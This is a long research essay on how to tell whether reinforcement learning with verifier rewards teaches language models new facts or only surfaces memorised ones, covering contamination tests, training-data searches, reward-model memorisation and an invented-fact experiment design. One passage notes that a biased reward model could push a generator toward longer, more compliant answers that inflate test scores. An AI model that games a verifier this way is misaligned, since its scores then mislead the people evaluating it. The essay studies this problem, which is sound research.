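Few developers publish their training data, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination in models' outputs. They gave a model the first part of a test question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B completed the same opening as a different question.

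The table gives percentages for the base models. LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems released in May 2025.

| Test | Rest of question reproduced from first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Same, Llama 3.1 8B | Right answer from first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Right answer from full question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
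| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The MATH-500 and AMC completions are hard to explain except by memorization. A model could guess some endings without having seen the questions, and Llama's results give a rough idea of how many. Llama completed 18% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80% of the text, and only 4% when given the first 60%.

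The rates of correct answers are harder to interpret. Llama's base model got 2.4% of the MATH-500 questions right from 60% of the text but only 1.6% from the full text, so we can't infer much about memorization from its low score. The instruction-tuned version got 15% right from 60% of the text. Either some truncated questions are easy to guess or Llama's training data also contained some of the test questions.

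The two AIME exams are the easiest to compare because they share a format. Given the full questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of 30 in 2024 and five of 30 in 2025. Given only the first 40% of each question, it still solved four from 2024 but none from 2025. The numbers are small, but they matter for the coverage curves that Yue and colleagues drew from AIME 2024. Their base model Qwen2.5-7B could complete four of those 30 questions from 60% of the text, so some of the 23 it solved may have come from memory. If so, the verifier still would not have supplied those answers, but the curve would overstate how many problems the base model could work out.

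A model with a low completion rate may still have seen the test. Given 60% of the text, the base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32% of the MATH-500 questions and the post-trained version only 6%, but the post-trained version still got 21% of the answers right. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with reinforcement learning, where applying GRPO to contaminated models made every detection method tried less accurate. The completion test should therefore be run on the base model, before any guidance. Even then it can miss light contamination, since the memorisation measures in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) were nearly perfect for heavily contaminated questions but poor for lightly contaminated ones.

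In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the partial-prompt test and found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. But in their later analysis, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training on uninformative rewards and right afterwards. They applied this rule even to Minerva, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the partial prompts. The rule assumes that only memory could have produced such a change, which is the point in dispute.

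### Problems generated after the model

Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, so that none could have appeared in Qwen2.5's training data. The problems take up to 20 steps and use whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in separate runs on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each kind for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the best of 16 samples from the base model. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, although they had raised scores on MATH-500, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorised answers.

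The two experiments differ in more than contamination. Many of the arithmetic answers have long decimals, so hardly any sample is exactly right. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the right-or-wrong verdict with a score that rises as the model's answer a approaches the correct answer b:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75 if the correct answer is 100, and an answer of 90 earns 0.45. A reward like this can carry more information than a verdict.

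Training may also have raised MATH-500 scores by getting Qwen2.5-Math-7B used to its official chat template. The model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it, so this alone could add about 20 points. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also saw large gains from random rewards in some runs on synthetic problems, so such a gain doesn't prove that a test leaked.

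Newly generated problems rule out copied answers but not familiar methods. Qwen2.5 could already add and multiply, and it learned to do so reliably over more steps. Some mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is an extreme case. Researchers had long assumed that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted this by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The model can't have copied the result, because nobody had it, but its training data may well have contained the ingredients of the proof.

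### Searching the training data

If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the test questions. The usual method cuts each question into short overlapping runs of tokens, called n-grams, and flags every training document that contains one of them. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers used runs of eight tokens for questions and found contamination in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. They note that this search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also accepts near-matches, and it flagged contaminated questions that an exact search had missed.

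Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the usual filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ from a test question in wording but teach what is needed to solve it. They found at least one for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. The MBPP result is to be expected, because the questions ask for common functions that any large collection of code will contain, such as one that flattens a nested list.

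They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. So contamination can enter during the training stage whose effect an experimenter wants to measure.

A leak can raise scores even on questions that did not leak, so held-out questions from the same benchmark are a weaker control than they seem. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy did not change on a related test, but the model was near chance there from the start. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, which may account for part of the gain.

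For factual questions, researchers can count how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained small models on the text. The models correctly answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occurred together. Searching for names was much less reliable than using the labels, because a name like "Buffalo" can mean a city or a football team. At worst, only 27% of the passages that a name search returned were about the right entity. A search for "Volvo" and "B58" would similarly return pages that compare Volvo's engines with BMW's.

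A low count does not prove that the generator lacks the knowledge. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models four-option questions about entities whose names occurred exactly once in the training data. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 68% right. Random guessing would give 25%, but the same model got about 44% right on questions about events after its training data ended, so informed guessing probably explains part of the 68%. The rate for informed guessing may be higher than 44%, because Ye and colleagues had discarded every question about these later events that any of their models could answer without seeing the options.

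Counts from a sample can also miss a fact entirely. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates frequencies in OLMo 2's data from a random 10% of the documents. A fact that occurs in ten documents would be absent from such a sample 35% of the time. For models with closed training data, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, outsiders can't count occurrences at all. Studies of recall training remove test questions about facts that their training questions cover, but this doesn't rule out that the model saw the remaining test facts in pretraining.

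### Facts newer than the model

A test dated after the training data ended can rule out prior knowledge without a search, but only if its answers depend on facts that nobody could have known by then. AIME 2025 doesn't meet this condition, because it applies old mathematics to new questions. Neither does a question written today about the B58, because its answer is decades old.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from financial facts. It currently has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about facts that became public that month, such as an interest-rate decision. For questions drawn from research reports, a second AI agent rereads the evidence and checks, among other things, that earlier information would not have been enough to answer them. Plotting a model's accuracy by month shows roughly when its knowledge ends.

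Developers' stated cutoff dates are a poor guide to whether the generator had already seen the test. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI had stated a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021.

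A measured drop in accuracy is not a safe cutoff either, because the training data may still include some later facts. *LLMLagBench* looks for the earliest date at which the training data may have ended, while a test for injection needs the latest possible date. *FinCutBench* looks for the month when accuracy reaches its lower level, which can still be above chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends the model's release date as a strict upper limit, except where developers later add information through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every question.

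Later training stages can add facts unevenly. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these drops may correspond to different stages of training. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, since the model declined 95% of the questions about the last period. A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events may hold facts it doesn't express. Training that discourages refusals would then bring out those facts, and this would again look like injection. *FinCutBench* reduces this problem in its main test by making the model choose one of four options.

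Some new facts are also predictable. Pęzik and colleagues kept only about a fifth of the 8,415 questions that a language model had drawn from news articles. One of the questions they rejected asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, compares each model's cutoff with the date when the events in a question began, because many were already under way before the models' training data ended. Telling a model to ignore what it knows can't replace testing it on new events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models given this instruction still benefited from knowing the outcomes. Since some guesses will still be right, the base model's accuracy on the new facts is a better baseline for guessing than 25%.

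The new questions may also be harder than the old ones. Difficulty probably explains much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's drop from 72.2% on MATH-500 to 7.0% on LiveMathBench, because the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B fell by an even larger proportion, from 43.6% to 3.0%, and its base model had shown little sign of memorising MATH-500. A model whose training data covers both periods can help separate difficulty from contamination, because if it also does worse on the newer questions, they are probably harder. Li and colleagues therefore compare different models on the same questions, and they keep the mix of topics and sources the same every month.

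### When the verifier has seen the test

A verifier may have seen the test too. Unlike an answer key, which is supposed to contain the answers, a reward model is supposed to judge quality in general. If it was trained on the test questions, it could reward answers it had memorised, and an experimenter would mistake this for good judgement.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation by training the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of human preference data. Each pair of responses was in 20 subsets and missing from five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair choose the response people preferred, minus the same average for models not trained on it.

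The reward models memorised many easy pairs, in which people had clearly preferred one response. They also relied on peculiarities of the data, namely signs of which chat model had written a response in one dataset and traits of users from a particular recruitment round in the other. On unseen pairs, they favoured longer responses and those that complied with the request. A verifier like this could train a generator to write longer, more compliant answers, and the generator's score on a test with the same biases would rise even though it had learned no new facts.

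The individual scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, although a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The study also tested preferences in conversation, not how many facts a reward model stores. An experimenter could adapt the method to facts by training one verifier with the test facts in its data and another without them, then comparing how the two score the right answers. Published scores for reward models need the same caution. Verhoeven and colleagues note that performance on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, fell markedly once its developers filtered out prompts similar to those in common training data.

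## When training on verdicts improves factual answers, where did the facts come from?

In the held-out-fact design, an experimenter divides factual questions, such as those about spouses or record labels, into two groups. The experimenter rewards a model for right answers to the first group and tests it on the second. The verifier never judges answers to the second group during training, so if the model then gets more of those questions right, the answers can't have come from the verifier. The model must have stored them already, worked them out, or become better at guessing.

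### Keeping rewarded facts out of the test

The two groups must contain different facts, not just different questions, and standard datasets don't guarantee this. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three of them for repeats. In Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, 32.5% of the test questions they checked had a paraphrase in the training set, and 63.6% of test questions had an answer that appeared in the training set. They trained BART, an older language model, on the questions and answers. It got 67.6% of the repeated questions right, 10.2% of new questions with a familiar answer, and 0.8% of questions with a new answer. Its overall score of 26.5% therefore came almost entirely from questions whose answers were in the training set.

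In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set. For each test question, a text-similarity model found up to ten similar training questions, and a language model decided whether any of them asked for the same relation about the same subject. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, or 8.6%. Lewis and colleagues had found that 32.5% of test questions had duplicates in the full training set, with an average of 2.8 duplicates each. Yang and colleagues used only about an eighth of the available training questions. A random eighth should contain a duplicate for at most about 10% of the test questions, so the filter seems to have caught most of them.

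By design, the filter keeps questions that share an answer but have different subjects. "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" count as separate facts. Rewarding "J.K. Rowling" on one question could make that name more likely on the other, so the verifier's answer key may still slightly affect the test results.

### Direct answers without reasoning

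Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The models had to answer with a single name or phrase and no written reasoning, which left them little room to derive the answer. A larger model compared each answer with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The questions came from four datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA (which covers both famous and obscure subjects) and SimpleQA (short questions chosen to be difficult).

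They compared this with three other kinds of training. Supervised training teaches the model the key's answer directly. Rejection fine-tuning has the model answer each question five times, trains it on one of its own correct answers, and repeats the process with the updated model. Preference training teaches the model to prefer the key's answer to its most common wrong answer. The table gives Llama's accuracy on held-out facts, in percent.

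| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| Supervised | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Preference | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| GRPO with verdicts | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

Llama had the largest gain, from 30.15% to 46.39% on Natural Questions. On the same dataset, OLMo rose from 22.8% to 36.9% and Qwen from 21.4% to 34.1%. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 15 points. PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, gave similar results to GRPO. Training on one dataset also improved scores on the others, except when SimpleQA was involved.

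Taking the most common of 32 or 64 answers from the untrained models hardly helped, because voting selects the answer the model already produces most often. Asking the untrained models to reason first helped some of them, but never as much as GRPO.

Supervised training gives the model every answer in the key, while a verdict carries at most one bit of information about an answer. If the held-out gain depended on information from the key, supervised training should therefore have produced a larger gain. On Natural Questions, however, supervised training slightly lowered Llama's score and raised the other two models' scores by only two or three points.

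An exception is PopQA, where supervised training achieved about three quarters of GRPO's gain for Llama and OLMo and nearly all of it for Qwen. PopQA builds its questions from templates for 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Any method that teaches the model what kind of answer fits each template could therefore raise the score without improving the model's memory.

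On SimpleQA, every model's score changed by less than one point. Before training, the models answered only 4–5% of the questions correctly, so few rollouts earned a reward. Training also used only 2,000 questions, compared with 10,000 for Natural Questions. The result therefore doesn't show that the models lacked the remaining facts.

### Which answers improved

Yang and colleagues then looked at the held-out questions that each model had answered wrongly when it took the most probable token at each step. They sampled 128 answers per question from the untrained model and counted the correct ones. The repair rate is the share of these questions that the trained model answers correctly.

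On Natural Questions, the repair rate was about 52% when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and 62% to 93% in the groups with the most correct samples. When none had been correct, it was still 6–13%. Training gave no rewards for these facts, so the model can't have found their answers during training and had them reinforced. A model may know a fact even if none of its 128 samples is correct, so some of the repairs are probably facts that it already knew but hardly ever produced.

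The judge's mistakes could explain some apparent gains. If the judge kept rejecting a model's right answer because of its phrasing, it would mark no samples for that question as correct. If training then changed only the phrasing, the model would appear to have recovered a stored fact that it could not produce before.

The coverage curves showed the same shift. After training, one or two samples per question often matched the coverage that the untrained models reached with 16 or 32. By 256 samples the two curves had nearly met, so the untrained models could already produce most of the answers that training made reliable. Training therefore can't have added many entirely new answers, but the curves don't show whether the untrained models recalled the correct answers or guessed them.

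Yang and colleagues also tested which training questions produced the gain. They sorted the questions by how many of 128 samples were correct before training, then trained separate models on groups of equal size. Training on questions with no correct samples recovered 83% of the gain from the full training set, on average across three models and two datasets. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70%, and training on those with at least 65 recovered 31%.

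The three figures add up to 184%, so the 83% can't be the zero-hit questions' share of the total gain. Different sets of facts can each produce much of the same improvement, which suggests that the models mainly learned something general about answering and that the particular facts mattered less.

### Rewarding facts the model had probably never seen

Another experiment extended this idea by training Qwen3-8B on facts that were probably missing from its memory. The experimenters took 5,000 questions from PopQA and counted how often each subject and its answer appeared close together in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They trained the model on 731 questions that it had answered wrong three times and whose subject and answer never appeared close together. They tested it on 208 questions that it had also answered wrong three times, but whose subject and answer appeared close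 together more than 100 times.

The training and test questions had no relations in common. The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres. Nearly half of the test questions were about composers, and the rest were about parents, capitals, birthplaces and a few other relations. A model therefore couldn't improve on the test just by learning which directors or genres were common answers.

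The experimenters varied how often the training used fresh rollouts, meaning answers sampled from the current version of the model.

| Training | New rollouts | Right answers out of 208 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with the key's answers | None | 2 | 0.96% |
| Supervised, with the model's own right answers | Collected once | 5 | 2.4% |
| GRPO | Collected once | 7 | 3.4% |
| GRPO | Every pass through the data | 16 | 7.7% |
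| Rejection fine-tuning | Repeatedly | 20 | 9.6% |
| GRPO | Continuously | 21 | 10.1% |

Accuracy before training was 0% because the experimenters had kept only questions that the model failed. The model might have answered some of these correctly in another run without any training. It answered two correctly after supervised training, which suggests that this effect is small, although supervised training could also have made some answers worse. After continuous GRPO, the model answered 21 of 208 questions correctly, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%.

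Collecting fresh rollouts repeatedly instead of once added 7.2 points to rejection fine-tuning, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 11.5. Later rollouts can include correct answers that earlier training has made more likely, while a fixed set contains only answers from the starting model.

Punishing wrong answers seemed to matter less. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on right answers, scored within half a point of GRPO. Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because GRPO did much better than rejection fine-tuning in their experiments. The two results may be compatible. The smaller test can't rule out a difference of four or five points either way. Yang and colleagues also refreshed the answers only once per pass for rejection fine-tuning, but at every step for GRPO.

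Counting how often a subject and its answer occur together in text is an imperfect way to decide what a model has seen. Qwen's developers haven't published its training data, and Mallen, Asai and colleagues caution in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) that counts from public text may not match those in a private collection. The method has better support when the counts come from the model's own training data. For OLMo models, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between these counts and how well a simple linear map captures the relation between subject and answer inside the model. The correlation was 0.66 for counts of the subject alone.

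Even an accurate count doesn't show that the model learned the fact. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on new facts tend to learn which words occur together, which is of little use beyond simple questions. If a composer and a piece are often mentioned together, that could help a model guess the composer even if it hasn't learned who composed what.

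These errors would affect the two groups differently. The separation of the groups is enough to rule out injection, because the verifier couldn't have passed on the test answers even if the model had already seen some of the 731 training facts. The counts support the claim that the model recalled the test facts, since the 21 right answers would otherwise have to be guesses.

The same researchers also tried a test that needs no training. They compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason, which did better on factual questions. They then prompted both to identify the type of fact, recall relevant facts and only then answer. On PopQA, this prompt raised DeepSeek-V3 from 43.0% to 56.9%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had led it by 8.3 points with direct answers, but the two were level with the new prompt. The gap shrank from 13.4 points to 6.5 for Qwen2.5-32B and grew slightly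 for Kimi-K2.

The prompt contained no information about the subjects, so the extra right answers must have come from the chat models themselves. Much of the reasoning models' lead therefore probably also came from better access to stored facts. The test can't explain the rest of the gap, which could come from new facts or from old ones that this prompt failed to bring out.

### Better recall or better phrasing?

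Training might also teach a model to phrase its answers in a way the verifier accepts. The model would then have known and expressed the fact before training, and its answers would score higher only because of their phrasing.

The human check of Yang and colleagues' judge gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The judge wrongly rejected more answers before training than afterwards. In samples of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, the number it accepted rose by 14, from 45 to 59, while the number the annotators accepted rose by only 8.

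Correcting Llama's results on Natural Questions for these false rejections would raise its accuracy from 30.2% to about 37.5% before training and from 46.4% to about 50.3% afterwards. The gain from training would shrink from 16 points to about 13. The correction is uncertain because the samples are small and mix two datasets and two models, but it would have to be far larger to eliminate the gain.

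Changing the reward is another check. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched the key exactly, Llama scored 32.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.4% under the judge. OLMo scored 24.2% compared with 36.9%, and Qwen 25.1% compared with 34.1%. They attribute the lower scores to exact matching making rewards too rare. Exact matching also rejects "Volvo Buses" when the key says "Volvo", so GRPO makes a right answer less likely.

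This comparison is some evidence against the phrasing explanation. Exact-match training strongly pushes a model toward the key's wording, which the judge would also accept. If wording accounted for most of the improvement, exact-match training should have produced more of it. But exact-match rewards are rarer, which would also slow the learning of a new answer style, so the comparison isn't decisive.

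Phrasing had a much larger effect in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. They gave a full reward for an exact match, half for a longer answer that contained the right one, and a small penalty for the wrong format. They measured accuracy both by exact match and by having another model extract a single answer from the response, then checking whether that answer contained the right one. The second measure ignores most differences in phrasing.

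| Test set | Exact match, before → after | Extracted answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points but the extracted answers improved by only 9.9, so nearly two thirds of the apparent gain came from the form of the answers. Some of the 9.9 points may also come from repeated questions, because Lewis and colleagues found duplicates for about a third of TriviaQA's usual test set. The gains of 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA are better evidence of improved recall. The 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA could be due to chance.

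Training the same model on correct reasoning that it had written beforehand raised its extracted score on TriviaQA to only 63.8%. As in the PopQA experiment, continually sampling new answers worked better than reusing old ones.

Training did not noticeably improve the written reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model first named Rabindranath Tagore and then answered Abdul Hamid, while the trained model directly answered Rudyard Kipling. When asked where a dam is, the trained model listed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering Mexico. The Kipling answer looks like recall, but the Mexico answer could easily be a guess.

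*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where short training runs mostly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy under lenient grading, which ignores format errors, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. With up to 64 attempts at each, the base model could solve all 29 of the examined problems that had gone from wrong to right.

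The form of the question can also matter. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model 1,000 invented capitals using only sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model could complete those sentences, but it averaged only 1.2% accuracy when prompted with "Capital of X:" written as a list item, or with "The capital of X:". Accuracy was 98.5% if the model had earlier practised other capitals in several formats, and 94.4% if it had practised with currencies instead.

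Even practice with wrong answers raised the average to 68.1%. The wrong answers can't have taught the model the new capitals, so it learned how to retrieve them. Jang and colleagues confirmed that the model already had the facts by adding one fixed set of numbers to its hidden state. They computed these numbers from prompts that didn't mention capitals, yet adding them raised accuracy on the list format from 0% to 92.1%.

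This experiment used supervised training, and Yang and colleagues' models had already learned to answer ordinary questions, so those models probably had less to gain from practice with formats. But the experiment shows how training on one set of facts can help a model recall others, and why the content of the training facts might hardly matter.

### Better guesses

A model can learn from rewarded facts which answers are common and guess those more often. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how accurate such guessing can be on LAMA, a set of facts for testing language models. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation was right 17.3% of the time. A simple word-counting classifier, with no information beyond the training examples, reached 24.6%.

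The classifier was right on 62% of questions about manufacturers because it learned that products with "BMW" in their name come from BMW. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, classes manufacturers as hard to guess because there are many possible answers. But that evidently doesn't make the answer hard to guess when the question contains a clue, such as the name "Volvo B58".

Zhong and colleagues then used training facts to find the prompts that got the most correct answers from BERT, an earlier language model. Accuracy on separate test facts rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. To see how much of this was guessing, they trained versions of BERT that started from random weights and so had no facts stored beforehand. They called a test fact easy if one of these models or the word-counting classifier got it right, and hard otherwise. The new prompts added 34 points on the easy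 facts but only about 9 on the hard ones. A better guesser might predict some of the hard facts too, so some of the 9-point gain may not be recall.

The same split could be applied to training with verdicts. Without it, the supervised results provide a partial check, because supervised training reveals the common answers at least as clearly as verdicts do. On Natural Questions, supervised training hardly improved any of Yang and colleagues' models, so learning the common answers probably explains little of GRPO's gain there, unless supervised training also damaged the models' recall. On PopQA, supervised training worked almost as well as GRPO, so it remains a serious possibility that the gain came from guessing common answers.

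Separating the relations, as the Qwen3 experiment did, is a stronger safeguard. But 25 of its 208 test questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, which have relatively few likely answers. If most of the 21 right answers were among those 25, the result would be much weaker evidence of recall. The reward also accepted any response that contained a right answer, which could train the model to name several candidates.

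Another check is to compare the gains on well-known and obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that for most relations, models answered questions about well-known subjects more accurately. Questions about countries were an exception, with high accuracy even for obscure subjects, probably because models can guess nationality from a name. If training improves recall, the gains should be larger for facts the model had more opportunity to learn, whereas guessing from names should help with obscure subjects too.

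Rewording the question also helps distinguish memory from guessing. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) treats an answer as a guess if it appears among a model's three most likely answers under only one of several wordings. This rule can misclassify known facts as guesses, because the results of Jang and colleagues show that a model can know a fact and still be able to give it in only one format. Consistent answers across wordings are therefore better evidence of memory than inconsistent answers are of guessing.

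### The rewarded facts themselves

Tests on held-out questions can't show what happened to the facts whose answers were rewarded in training. When Yang and colleagues trained a model only on questions it had never answered correctly in 128 samples, the average reward started near zero and rose steadily. They interpret this as the model starting to express suppressed knowledge. But the same curve would appear if rewards had turned lucky guesses into memorised answers, which would be injection.

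Both processes could happen in the same run. The gain on held-out questions would still come from the generator, but accuracy on the training questions would reflect both facts the generator already knew and facts it learned from the verdicts.

Some evidence from physics suggests that rewards can have effects limited to the questions that receive them. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the share of successful attempts from 10% to 28%. It also tested four ways of supplying the physical modelling that the problems required, but none showed a benefit on held-out problems beyond that of ordinary training. The model may have learned solutions that didn't transfer, or the methods may have failed to teach it the physics.

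The 731 rare facts in the Qwen3 experiment would be a better test for injection, because the model had probably not stored them. If accuracy on those facts rose and the gain persisted after rewording, that would suggest that training had added them. Even then, some of the facts might have appeared in Qwen's unpublished training data, which only invented facts can rule out.

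## What happens when only the verifier knows the facts?

A generator may have seen any real fact before, so an experimenter can use invented facts instead. Suppose the experimenter invents a woman called Tavia Morrow, gives her a random three-digit locker code, 417, and records it only in the verifier's answer key. The generator answers "What is Tavia Morrow's locker code?" many times, and training rewards the answers that match the key. The experimenter then disconnects the verifier and asks the question again, both in the same words and in new ones.

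The generator can't recall the code, because the code didn't exist before the experiment, and can't derive it, because it is random. It could still guess one person's code by luck, so the experimenter invents a thousand people, each with a random code. Guessing would get about one code right. Ten right answers would be far more than luck could plausibly explain, so the knowledge must have come from the verdicts or from a leak, meaning any other route by which information about the key reaches the generator.

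### Inventing facts that nobody can guess

Researchers already have methods for inventing facts, mostly from studies of supervised training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses fictional people with unique names and six random attributes: birthdate, birthplace, university, major, company and location. No attribute can be inferred from the others. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) pairs generated subjects with answers sampled from a list. For example, it gives the fictional Kalindor the capital Nowy Targ, a real town in Poland.

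Pairing countries with capitals at random matters more than making up their names. If a language model invented both a country and its capital, it would tend to choose names that sound alike, and another language model might guess the capital from the country.

The reversed questions also need planning. The fictional biographies in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) are a useful model, because their 39 relations include eight inverse pairs, such as child and parent, and each relation has three wordings. An experimenter could train on two wordings of "Who is the parent of X?" and keep the third wording and the question "Who is the child of Y?" for the test. If locker codes are assigned at random, some people will share a code, and a question like "Whose locker code is 417?" may have more than one right answer. With a thousand people and a thousand possible codes, only about 37% of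 people would have a code to themselves.

### The four arms

The experiment needs four arms, which are parallel runs that start from the same base model and use the same questions. N is the number of possible answers.

| Arm | What training provides | Accuracy on the true key if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|
| True key | Verdicts based on the true key | Above 1/N if verdicts can inject facts |
| Shuffled key | Verdicts based on a key that gives each person someone else's code | About 1/N |
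| Supervised | The right answers themselves | High |
| No training | Nothing | About 1/N |

The untrained model should score 1/N no matter which answers it favors. Even a model that always answers "123" would be right for one person in a thousand on average, because the experimenter drew the codes at random. A higher score means the questions reveal something about the codes.

Training on the shuffled key teaches the answer format and the overall frequency of each code, but no true pairings. If it raises accuracy on the true key, the true-key arm's gain isn't good evidence of injection. The two arms should also learn their codes equally fast, since one random key should be as hard to learn as another. If the true codes are easier to learn, the names must contain clues to them.

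The supervised arm is the positive control. It shows whether this model can store the facts at all with the chosen settings, and how well stored facts carry over to new questions. *How do language models learn facts?* notes that varied wording is crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorise text, so this arm's training data should state each fact in several differently worded sentences. Even then, the arm may fail on reversed questions, since nearly all the models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* did worse on those when they had to produce the answer. If both arms fail on reversed questions, the failure is not evidence about verdicts in particular.

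If the true-key arm scores well above 1/N on reworded questions and the shuffled-key arm does not, the result is injection. If the gain appears only with the exact training questions, the model has learned to associate a particular string of words with a code, which is a much weaker kind of knowledge. If the true-key arm stays at 1/N while the supervised arm succeeds, the model could have stored the facts but didn't learn them from the verdicts within that training budget. If the supervised arm fails as well, we can't conclude anything about verdicts from the experiment.

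Experimenters can also invent extra people whom the training questions never mention. The verifier can't have taught the model these people's codes, so if the model gets any better at giving them, there is a leak.

### How long a blind search should take

A generator that knows nothing about the key has to find each answer by chance before training can reward it. With N equally likely answers and 16 rollouts per question, a group contains at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)¹⁶. The expected number of training steps up to the first hit is therefore

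1 / (1 − (1 − 1/N)¹⁶).

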